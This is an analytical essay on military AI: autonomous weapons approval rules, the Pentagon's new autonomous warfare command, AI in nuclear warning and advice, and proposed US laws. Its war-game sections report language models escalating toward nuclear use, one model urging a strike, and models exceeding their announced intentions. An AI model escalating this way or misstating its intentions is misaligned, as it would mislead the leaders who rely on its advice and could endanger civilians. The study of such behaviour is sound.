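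Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa that he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, AP reported. But he said people must have confidence that "it's going to deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". This condition is about results, so a force could meet it without approving each attack. The force would need evidence from tests, however, and testers can seldom prove that wrong attacks are rare enough.

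### The case for a person in every loop

Many campaigners would prefer a general rule that no system may attack until a person approves the target. One reason is that the person who approved an attack could be held responsible for it. Fortune (2026) reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer, resigned from OpenAI in March 2026, citing "lethal autonomy without human authorization" as a line that deserved more deliberation.

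Supporters of mandates reply that the commander who signs one is also responsible. An article in The Cipher Brief proposes extending responsibility to the developers, testers and policymakers who decided what the system could do, which is sensible but incomplete. The commander can answer for sending the munition to the valley, but she never saw the lorry it hit. Unless the mandate names the person who accepted the risk of such a mistake, an inquiry may find that each person approved part of the operation but nobody accepted that risk.

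In Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch argues from the law of war, calling for safeguards that assess proportionality and guarantee distinction.

How long a legal judgment stays valid depends on how fast the situation changes. A commander at sea who finds no civilian ships nearby can rely on that finding for at least some minutes. In a town, a family can walk into the street after the munition is launched, and the commander's judgment about acceptable harm is then out of date. The law therefore gives a strong reason to require approval, or at least a very short mandate, wherever civilians are moving around.

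Anthropic objects to today's AI running autonomous weapons because it behaves too unpredictably, so this objection would no longer apply if tests showed enough improvement. People who argue that a person must answer for every death would object even to a system that made no mistakes.

Common Dreams links its concern about AI weapons to scale, because these weapons let a force select far more targets far faster. Weapons that run the same software also share its faults. Suppose 1,000 drones each attack once a day and 1 per cent of attacks go wrong. If the errors are independent, the force makes about ten mistakes a day and has time to notice a pattern. If instead every attack in snow goes wrong because of a software fault, no others do, and it snows one day in a hundred, the average is still ten a day, but 1,000 mistakes happen on each snowy day.

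A person who reviews each target could stop most mistaken attacks, provided they can see what the software got wrong. Requiring a human check after a small number of attacks would also help, and it would need fewer people. This may be the best compromise for swarms, though it would not prevent mistaken attacks on the first few targets.

### The case against a general rule

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has argued for letting systems act without approval for each step because some attacks leave little time to respond. His main example is a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he said on a podcast that an operator might not be able to tell by eye what the interceptor was aiming at, and that an automatic response in space would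 carry little risk. He also asked who could oppose a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers.

Hardly anyone would object to a laser that fires on drones without approval for each shot, if it can tell a drone from a light aircraft. Like Phalanx, these are easy cases, and they don't show that software should choose a truck in a valley as a target. According to Michael, Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm, though the company disputes parts of his account of the talks. He objected that nobody could predict every use for the next twenty years. Exceptions in a government rule wouldn't have to last that long, because NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon to review its directive every year. Michael also said that the military is developing procedures that allow different levels of autonomy according to risk, which is fairly close to a rule with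 exceptions.

CSIS's argument about lost communications is stronger for drones at the front, where jamming is constant. A strict rule would ground many of them or leave them useless in the air. But the rule could still allow a drone to finish an attack that somebody has approved. Jamming therefore justifies letting a drone choose its target only when people can't identify targets beforehand, which will sometimes happen, especially with mobile air defences.

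The argument about adversaries is harder to answer. According to a Cipher Brief article, full human control against an enemy operating at machine speed "guarantees we lose before we can control anything". CSIS adds that Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates. This is convincing where the two sides act against each other within seconds, as in missile defence and some cyber attacks. It is much less convincing for strikes on buildings, because bombing the wrong school in two minutes isn't useful, even if an enemy can do it. An army that gives up human approval can also mistakenly destroy its own vehicles faster. Coyle answers that the United States can shape international norms, and points to the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. Those treaties show that a ban can spread, but some major military powers never joined them, so they don't show that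 a ban would bind the adversary in question.

The Cipher Brief article also objects that an approval that has become a formality adds delay without adding safety. But it offers two remedies: a force can slow the system or narrow its task until the review works, or it can admit that the system is autonomous and design controls for that. Opponents of the general rule tend to quote the second remedy.

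He also wants rules that separate reversible actions from irreversible ones and contained effects from uncontained ones. That seems better than a single rule, which would either ban the destroyer's gun or treat switching it on as approval of every shot. A force could require approval of each target by default and allow a mandate only after showing that a person can't decide in the time available and that nobody could have chosen the specific target earlier. The ship's gun would meet both conditions. The munition over the valley would fail the first whenever its video link works and an operator is free to watch, because a launcher usually stays in place for longer than it takes to look at it.

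### Project Agincourt

The biggest planned American user of these systems is the Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters meant to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the forces. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A one-year effort called Project Agincourt is to prepare the command by 1 October 2027. Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit (the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms), leads the project with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief.

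*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a 30 November memo in which West and Strasiser set out the command's deadlines and mission. The Pentagon is to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December and send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. If no legislation follows, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the president can create the command himself, but the commander needs Senate confirmation and the wider budget powers may need a law. Senators have also proposed a robotics command of their own. The approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly, adapt them and win "the cost exchange", and as quoted it does not mention human judgment.

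No rule on who would approve an attack by these systems appears to be public. The closest is the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memorandum that Hegseth signed on 29 June. It created the office that, according to the National Law Review, leads Agincourt. The office decides when a system is ready for mass production, oversees operational testing, sets safety certification standards and can halt fielding. But its power to direct other organisations' staff does "not extend to the operational employment of military forces". Operational commanders would presumably approve attacks or issue mandates under their rules of engagement, within the limits of the 2023 directive.

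The directive's double review should still apply to any autonomous weapon in the project that isn't exempt. The June memorandum set up a board to guide the new office. The deputy secretary chairs it, and its members include the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and two under secretaries. At each stage of the review, two of the three reviewing officials sit on this board, and the third, the under secretary for policy, isn't listed as a member. The deputy secretary can also waive the review. Such overlap is common among senior officials, but here they would be reviewing programmes they had helped to push, under an instruction that "speed of execution is paramount".

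The Pentagon will decide which systems to expand by testing them in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). West and Strasiser wrote in October that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", MeriTalk reported. This is a good point, because a drone that works on a test range may be useless under jamming. Systems still need review beforehand, since the directive counts a prototype as fielded once a force makes it available for operations.

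Combat is also a poor place to find out whether a system attacks the wrong things. A force can count destroyed vehicles from video the same day, but it may take months to learn that one was a farm lorry, and may never learn it if no one investigates. If commanders choose between two swarms by comparing targets destroyed per dollar, they will tend to favour the one with the looser mandate, and a supervisor who presses stop will make her swarm look worse. The project could correct for this by recording every stop, lost link and attack outside the mandate, and by counting an attack as a success only after someone has confirmed what it hit.

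## Nuclear weapons and escalation in a crisis

Nobody can recall a nuclear missile in flight, and no nuclear-armed government has announced that it wants software to decide on a launch. AI is more likely to affect the decision earlier, through the warnings, estimates and advice given to a leader who has only minutes to use them.

### Six steps from warning to launch

A long-range missile takes about thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine may take less than half that. A state that wants to retaliate before the missiles arrive has to complete six steps in that time:

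| Step | What AI could do | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Pick out a launch in satellite and radar data | Sunlight or a research rocket looks like an attack |
| Assessment | Estimate the number of missiles, their targets and the attacker's purpose | A confident estimate depends on one sensor |
| Planning | Match warheads to targets and list the options | The list leaves out waiting |
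| Advice | Summarise the crisis and recommend an option | The answer changes with the wording of the question |
| Transmission | Route the order and check that it is genuine | A false order passes the check |
| Launch | Fire without any action by a crew | Nobody is left to refuse |

The Pentagon is already preparing to use AI near the first few steps. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for connecting the command networks of all the services, known as JADC2. The strategy uses AI mainly to "make sense" of incoming data so that commanders can decide faster. The fourth of its five priorities is to bring nuclear command, control and communications into the same plan. This connects systems that used to be more separate, so a fault in shared data could mislead both a general fighting a conventional war and the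 officers who advise the president, even if no language model reads missile warnings.

*Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) sets out a reasonable argument that AI in early warning could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Missed attacks matter too, because an enemy that expects to go undetected has more reason to strike first.

Few scholars want to automate the launch itself. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin came close in 2019, when they wrote that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". Automation is attractive because an enemy may find a threat to retaliate more believable if no frightened person can call it off. But it is also dangerous, because nobody could call off a response to a false alarm.

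### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

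In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for treating the warning as a false alarm. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He didn't trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground radars showed nothing, although it was too early for them to detect much. He also admitted that he had never been sure.

Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so the common claim that he prevented a nuclear war by himself is probably too strong. If he had confirmed the attack, senior officers and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, would have had to decide what to do, and they might well have waited for radar data. But tension was high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and the leaders would have had a human officer's confirmation of the attack.

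A ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons would have made no difference during the Soviet false alarm of 1983. If Petrov had passed on the alarm and Andropov had ordered retaliation, people would have made every decision, acting on a warning caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds.

Petrov relied on his expectation of what an American attack would look like, which wasn't programmed into the warning system. A programmer could have added a rule that five missiles are too few for a first strike, but an enemy who learned of the rule could exploit it by launching five missiles first.

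Judging whether an alarm is real requires outside knowledge, such as whether there is a crisis. Suppose the chance of an attack on a quiet day is one in a million, and the warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. An alarm on a quiet day then has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If a crisis raises the daily chance of an attack to one in 10,000, the same alarm has about a 50 per cent chance of being real.

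AI that made false alarms ten times rarer would raise those figures to about 9 and 91 per cent. This would be a real improvement, because officers would face fewer false alarms. But they would also believe each alarm more readily, and in a crisis one alarm in eleven would still be false. (All these probabilities are invented. Nobody knows the real chance of an attack on a given day.)

### The first war games with language models

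Researchers can't observe how AI affects a real nuclear crisis, so they have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early experiment, which tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

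In each game, one model played all eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences. The games started from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. Each model played ten games from each starting point, for a total of 150 games.

The researchers scored each action by severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for neutral actions, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear action. They then averaged the daily totals across the countries. All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated by a statistically significant amount over the whole game. GPT-3.5's average score rose the most in the peaceful scenario, from 10 to 26.

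Most of the models rarely or never chose nuclear strikes. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 chose none in any scenario. In the peaceful scenario, nuclear actions made up about 0.2 per cent of the choices by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, but 7 per cent of those by GPT-4-Base. Before one attack, GPT-4-Base wrote in its reasoning, "We have it! Let's use it." Companies don't normally offer such a base model to the public, though Rivera and colleagues point out that users can sometimes undo safety training.

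This experiment had no human players. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) studied 214 national-security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised an American president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. In the first of two moves, they recommended a response to a crowd of Chinese militia boats and set rules for a new AI weapon. In the second, they responded to China's reaction after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

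GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, each simulating a whole team's discussion and choices. The researchers ran 80 games per configuration. They compared how often people and models chose each of 21 actions, and also subtracted the number of de-escalatory actions from the number of aggressive ones. GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9.

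After a de-escalatory first move, the human teams had a 65 per cent chance of choosing aggressive actions in the second move, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4, 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. It may have been responding to the first priority, which was to protect American lives.

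The simulated teams also hardly argued. The researchers described their discussions as a "farcical harmony". It made no significant difference whether the instructions called the players strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. A president who asked such a model to simulate a debate among advisers would hear the same opinion from each of them.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in a game that was about nuclear weapons from the start. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

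On each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions. Once a model escalated to nuclear actions, each action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more severe, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident.

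| Share of its 14 appearances in which a model reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or above) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear use or a higher rung (450 or above) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack (850 or above) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne reports that 95 per cent of games involved tactical nuclear use, but this overstates what he measured. He counted every action at 450 or above on the escalation ladder, including those at 850 and 950, which are only threats. This may have little effect on the total, because he found only three strategic threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon. It could have a larger effect on the figure for a single model, which might have answered an opponent's strike with only a threat.

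The figures for all-out war also include accidental outcomes. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule made its choices of 725 and 950 more severe.

No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when it was losing badly. The most conciliatory action any model took was a return to the pre-crisis positions, which made up 7 per cent of all actions.

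GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on the scenario. In games without a deadline, its median peak escalation level was 175, the level for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, its median peak was 900 and it won six of eight. GPT-5.2 would have looked cautious to a safety tester who saw only the games without a deadline.

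### What the games can and can't tell us

Payne's game rewards escalation. The side that chooses the higher rung of the escalation ladder gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins. The rules therefore more or less guarantee that a model showing restraint loses territory. Payne treats GPT-5.2's losses as support for the theory that rivals exploit restraint, but restraint would lose under his rules whether or not that theory is true.

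The rules also penalize nuclear war too little. Both sides lose forces, but deaths don't affect the score. Mutual destruction ends the game only if both sides choose all-out war on the same turn, so a state that launches alone can win. A real attacker would have to expect retaliation from surviving submarines.

Some of the prompts also encourage escalation. In the first-strike scenario, Payne told the models that hesitation meant "total annihilation" and that success required decisive nuclear action. He replies that the same prompts produced very different behaviour in different models. This shows that the choice of model matters, but not how often any of them would escalate after a more neutral briefing. He also acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

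The number of games is also small. Claude never chose all-out war in 14 appearances, but that result is consistent with a true rate of nearly 20 per cent. The two studies also used different scenarios, so comparing them doesn't show that models became more warlike between 2024 and 2026. Rivera and colleagues' main results came from simulations that began in a world at peace, while Payne's models began in a nuclear confrontation under rules that favoured the bolder side.

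In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) found that changing a model's settings or instructions can make it escalate much less. They repeated the peaceful version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small open model with little safety training, and ran ten games for each change. The average escalation score was 6.37 at the original settings. Making the model's word choices less random reduced the score to 3.33. Telling the model to consider ways to de-escalate before acting reduced it to 2.76, 57 per cent below the original score, and eliminated nuclear actions.

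Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results do show that the earlier escalation scores weren't fixed properties of the technology. But if fewer than 50 extra words can make a model escalate much less, a hurried officer's wording could presumably make it escalate more. Even with the best instructions, the scores rose during the game. The game also didn't measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that always recommended surrender would have scored very well.

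Payne's games had no human players, so they can't show that people would have done better. People also behave differently in war games, where nobody can die. Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game involving senior officials, ended in a huge nuclear exchange, according to the political scientist Paul Bracken. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is better evidence of human restraint, though luck may have played a part.

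*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) extends this kind of testing to proliferation and arms control. More scenarios would help, but the largest gap is that the models chose the actions in these war games, and none of the experiments measured whether a model's advice changes a human leader's decision.

Researchers could fairly easily test how much a model's advice affects escalation. They could give experienced officials the same simulated crisis, randomly assign each a human adviser, a model or no adviser, and compare how far they escalate. Until someone does, the evidence supports caution about model advice but doesn't show how much it would change a president's decision.

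### How advice can escalate a crisis

When an AI advises a leader, its forecasts matter more than its moves, and the models in Payne's study made a forecast every turn. Claude predicted the opponent's action to within 50 points 66 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 51 per cent for Gemini. That is fairly good, but 6 per cent of Claude's forecasts were at least 200 points too low, as were 8 per cent of Gemini's and 11 per cent of GPT-5.2's. On this scale, 200 points is the difference between a nuclear test meant as a warning and a nuclear strike on troops. At Claude's rate, a leader who received a forecast on each of 16 turns would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one such underestimate, assuming the errors were independent.

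Some of the worst errors came late. GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it did, so Gemini predicted restraint again and lost to a nuclear attack on that turn. A human analyst could easily make the same mistake, but automation bias could keep a leader from questioning a model's forecast after a series of good ones.

False data can be even more dangerous when several systems share it. In the earlier crisis example, a satellite alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being real. If a ground radar that is equally reliable and works independently also reports missiles, the chance of a real attack rises to 99.99 per cent. If software has fed the satellite's report into the radar display, the chance is still 50 per cent. A leader who can't tell these cases apart could order retaliation, nearly certain that an attack is under way, when the chance is only 50 per cent.

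If software cuts the assessment from eight minutes to two, the leader has six more minutes to telephone the other side or wait for another sensor, but planners could also come to expect an answer within those two minutes. Payne's results are another reason for concern, because a prompt written during a nuclear crisis will nearly always contain a deadline. Staff could check the deadline's effect by putting the question to the model many times, with and without the deadline, and showing the leader how much the recommendations vary. Large variation would mainly show that the advice depends on the wording.

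Each side's systems may also react to the other's. Suppose one country moves its bombers to new airfields to protect them. The other country's software classifies the move as preparation for an attack and recommends a higher alert. The first country's software detects the alert and recommends a still higher one. People approve every step, and each looks like a reasonable response to the one before.

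In a crude model of escalation, each side answers the other's last move with one *k* times as strong, so after *n* replies tension is *k*ⁿ times its original level. Ten replies reduce tension to about a tenth of that level if *k* is 0.8, but multiply it by about six if *k* is 1.2. The people approving replies can stop the escalation only if they notice that *k* is above 1, which is hard to see from a single reply. If software shortens the time between replies from a day to an hour, they have ten hours to notice over ten replies instead of ten days.

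Payne's games suggest that *k* depends on which models are involved. Two copies of Claude reached the nuclear rungs by turn 4 and finished their game by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2, in a different scenario without a deadline, played 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Across all the games, only a quarter of nuclear-level actions led the opponent to de-escalate on the next turn. The models often went further than they had announced, and Claude exceeded its stated intention in 60 to 70 per cent of its moves above the lowest rungs. A government could badly underestimate the other side's next move if its adviser takes such announcements at face value.

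### Pledges and existing law

In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, the United Kingdom and France promised to maintain "human control and involvement" in actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. The United States made a similar promise in its Nuclear Posture Review that year, and the United Kingdom promised in its 2022 policy on military AI to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. China and the United States reached a narrower understanding in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

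"Informing" is the most useful word in the three countries' pledge because it covers the steps before the leader's decision, including Petrov's. "Involvement" is much weaker, because even an officer who forwards a machine's alarm without checking it is involved. A government could therefore keep its pledge and still lose the benefit of having a person there.

These are also political promises, which a later government can drop. The Trump administration doesn't seem to have publicly withdrawn the American promise, though NSPM-11 ended the 2024 framework that barred agencies from removing humans from nuclear decisions.

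Congress put some of the principle into law in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025. Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of communications from commanders and the requirement for positive human action to carry out a president's decision. This covers the last two steps, transmission and launch, reasonably well. But it is a statement of policy with no penalty, and it doesn't directly address how AI may shape the warning or advice the president receives.

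### A launch ban and a targeting ban

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a firmer rule in its draft of the next NDAA. The draft would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban since 2023.

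Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, proposed wider restrictions the same month. *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a summary from her office, describes a ban on AI for both nuclear weapon use and target selection. Other nuclear uses of AI would count as "high-consequence" and need written approval from an under secretary of defence or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They would also require realistic tests, logs, continuous monitoring and, normally, 15 days' notice to Congress.

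| Use of AI | Committee's launch ban | Gillibrand's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning and assessment | Allowed | Probably allowed with senior approval |
| Selection of nuclear targets | Allowed | Banned |
| Advice on whether to launch | Allowed if a person decides | Unclear, because "use" could include advice |
| Transmission of a person's order | Probably allowed | Probably allowed with senior approval |
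| Decision to launch | Banned | Banned |

The launch ban would prevent the kind of automatic retaliation that Lowther and McGiffin suggested. No one in the American government appears to be planning such a system, so the ban would change little at first. It would still be worth having, because a future president who feared losing the country's leaders to a surprise attack might be tempted to automate retaliation.

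The targeting ban would affect more of the work that people may want AI to do. In a crisis, an image model could search for mobile missile launchers and propose which ones to hit with nuclear weapons. The committee's text would allow this as long as a person ordered the launch. Gillibrand's ban would leave the choice of targets to people, which would at least prevent the president from receiving a strike plan based on a model mistaking a timber lorry for a launcher.

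The bill could also make the other side slightly less afraid of losing its mobile launchers. A country that thinks AI can find all of them has a reason to fire first. But the reassurance would be limited, since foreign governments couldn't check American software. Unless the bill defines target selection broadly, the military could also use the same model to track the launchers for conventional strikes.

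Where Congress draws the line would matter a great deal, because planners have long used computers to match warheads to targets and Congress presumably doesn't want to end that practice. Congress would also have to specify who has selected the targets when an officer picks 20 launchers from a model's list of 200.

Neither ban would have prevented the false alarm of 1983. Gillibrand's approval process might expose a weak warning system before it enters service, but testers would have to think of conditions like the sunlight reflecting off clouds that caused the 1983 alarm. A more direct safeguard would build on the American practice of checking satellite warnings against radar. It would require the two sources to have separate sensors and software, and would show the duty officer the raw data from each.

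## Laws proposed in the United States Congress

A president could order separate sensors and software for nuclear warnings, but the next president could cancel the order. Most American rules on who approves military uses of AI are just as easy to change. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon, and NSPM-11 ended the 2024 framework without needing approval from outside the executive branch.

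Some members of Congress want a statute mainly because a law stays in force until both chambers and the president agree to change it, or two thirds of each chamber override a veto. A law also gives congressional committees a standard to hold officials to and a reason to withhold money. Those committees would do much of the enforcement, because American courts rarely hear cases about targeting decisions.

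Statutory definitions can also stop the Pentagon from changing what a term means. GAO found that the department's January 2026 strategy gave "Responsible AI" a new meaning. The *HALO Act* (2026), a Senate bill by California Democrat Adam Schiff, defines the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI "as in effect on January 1, 2025". If a later defence secretary rewrote the plan, the law would still refer to the earlier version.

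The Anthropic dispute was another reason for the bill. Senator Coons's office wrote in *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026) that the bill followed Pentagon attempts to blacklist companies that insisted on safeguards.

### Five Senate bills

Democratic senators had introduced five main bills by mid-June 2026. The table compares them. A dash means Just Security's comparison of the bills cites no specific provision.

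| | Gillibrand | Slotkin | Schiff | Kelly–Subramanyam | Coons–Reed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | Nuclear weapons, lethal targeting, cyber operations, autonomous weapons, domestic analysis | Nuclear launch, domestic surveillance, lethal autonomous weapons | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons and "AI capabilities" |
| Who approves or answers | An under secretary or the vice chairman, in writing; Congress for most autonomous weapons | The defence secretary, for a waiver | A commander answers for each engagement or class of engagements | Commanders and operators keep "ultimate human responsibility" | The under secretary for research and engineering, who consults the vice chairman before fielding |
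| Testing | Realistic, with an adversary where feasible | For a waiver, error rate no higher than trained operators' | Realistic, with civilians present | Tests and design features that help people understand the system | Realistic, against an adaptive enemy |
| Records | Logs good enough for an investigation | — | Repository of incidents and failures | Records of targeting decisions | Data collected after initial testing |
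| Reports to Congress | Normally 15 days before first use | — | Monitoring and reporting after deployment | — | Yearly until 2037 |
| Domestic surveillance | Banned, with exceptions | Banned | — | — | Banned unless other law allows it |
| Exceptions and waivers | Local defence, force protection, cybersecurity, non-lethal force | The secretary can waive the weapons ban | — | — | Many defensive weapons, non-lethal cyber tools, mines, systems that aren't weapons |

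The bills would treat the munition circling over the valley in search of enemy launchers very differently. Senator Gillibrand's bill would ban it because hunting for launchers in enemy territory is not local defence. The defence secretary could ask for an exemption, but Congress would have to pass a joint resolution and the president would have to sign it. The exemption would last three years, according to the section-by-section summary from her office.

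The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, sponsored by Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, would require only one official to review the munition before prototyping and again before fielding. That official is the under secretary for research and engineering, who also leads the push to adopt AI. The Pentagon's directive requires three officials at each stage. The department could keep the other two signatures as a matter of policy, but the law would not require them.

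A bipartisan House bill, which Axios first reported, would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon. Because of the word "or", a supervisor who can stop the weapon might satisfy this requirement. But the bill also has a five-year rule that AI-generated targets be checked against a non-AI source. That rule could bar the use of a munition that finds its target after launch, when nobody is there to check.

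Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, also worked with Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, on a less restrictive bill. According to Just Security, it would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects the skills and performance of the people who use it, and to identify the jobs where those effects matter most. The other bills do little about officers who lose the ability to judge a target because software has always done it for them.

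### A targeting tool under Gillibrand's bill

Directive 3000.09 does not cover the program that ranked the truck second. Senator Gillibrand's bill would cover it, because the text from her office lists "target recommendation for lethal operations" among the uses the Pentagon must designate as high-consequence. The Pentagon would have 180 days to set up the process.

Before the program could support a real mission, testers would have to try it in realistic conditions. Those tests ought to include timber lorries, decoys and out-of-date files. Lawyers would review the program, and the department would document its intended missions, known limitations and ways of failing. If the image model mistakes lorries for launchers, the department should record that before any commander relies on the ranking. Operators would need training and clear procedures for overriding the program, and there would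 have to be a fallback in case it failed.

An under secretary of defence or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would then determine in writing that the program met the requirements. But the department would have to complete each step only "as appropriate to the application", so the official who wants the program in service would have some room to decide which steps apply.

The Pentagon would have to notify the armed services committees at least 15 days before deployment, with a summary of the tests and the names of the accountable decision-makers. In extraordinary circumstances, it could notify them up to 48 hours afterwards. But this duty applies only to the first deployment of a category of applications. If the Pentagon treats target recommendation as one category, it might notify Congress of the first such program but not later ones.

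Once the program is in use, its supplier would have to report a security breach, such as stolen model weights or poisoned training data, within 72 hours, and worrying behaviour by the model within seven days. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell Congress, so Congress might not hear about worrying behaviour for two weeks. American and Israeli forces struck 17,000 targets in Iran in 40 days, according to a count by the monitoring group Airwars cited in Just Security. At that pace, they would strike about 6,000 more in two weeks. The Pentagon could stop using the model before Congress is told.

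A supplier might never report the lorry problem. These duties apply to suppliers of "frontier" models, which are large or general-purpose models designated by the defence secretary, and a small vehicle detector probably isn't one. The definition of worrying behaviour also mentions risks to national security and to the department's operations, personnel and systems, but not to civilians. The secretary could add other kinds of incident, but a supplier that can't see into a closed network would mostly report faults it found elsewhere.

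### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee put military AI rules into its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, which it approved 18 to 9 in June. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) calls this the committee's first attempt to regulate military AI. According to the Arms Control Association, the text mostly follows the Coons–Reed bill and includes large parts of the bill by Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Republican majority accepted the rules into the base text.

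The draft would keep the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to Just Security, the second phrase is defined to mean that commanders or operators must be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" the system's use of force, ensure that it complies with the law, and understand the operational context.

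This definition is clearer than anything in the directive, and a commander who sees only a score of 0.91 would arguably not understand the context. But it sets no minimum time or amount of information. Just Security asks whether an operator who must quickly validate hundreds of recommendations can exercise independent judgment at all, and the draft leaves that question to the Pentagon.

Systems would also need a fail-safe that allows manual control, which is harder to provide for a drone that has lost its radio link than for a ship's gun. Read strictly, this requirement would exclude many of the drones the Pentagon most wants, unless the Pentagon accepts an automatic return or shutdown instead.

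The most useful part may be the requirement that a system keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets. For the truck, these could include the video frame, the satellite image, the intercept, the model version, the truck's score and the reason it ranked second. Investigators could then at least tell which targets came from software, which Central Command said it "did not know" about the series of strikes that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq.

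The "logic" is harder to record. A ranking program can record that it gave a radio intercept twice the weight of a photograph, but an image model has no comparable list of reasons for calling a tube a missile. Engineers can record the model's input, its output and which parts of the image most influenced the score. That is enough to rerun the case later, which is probably what an investigator needs.

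The draft would also create an incident repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If analysts in several regions each rejected a few lorries that the software had labelled as launchers, someone reading all the entries together could see a fault in the model that each analyst had taken for a minor nuisance. Someone has to decide what counts as a near miss, though, because if 20 of 29 alerts are lorries, analysts who must fill in a form for each will soon stop doing so.

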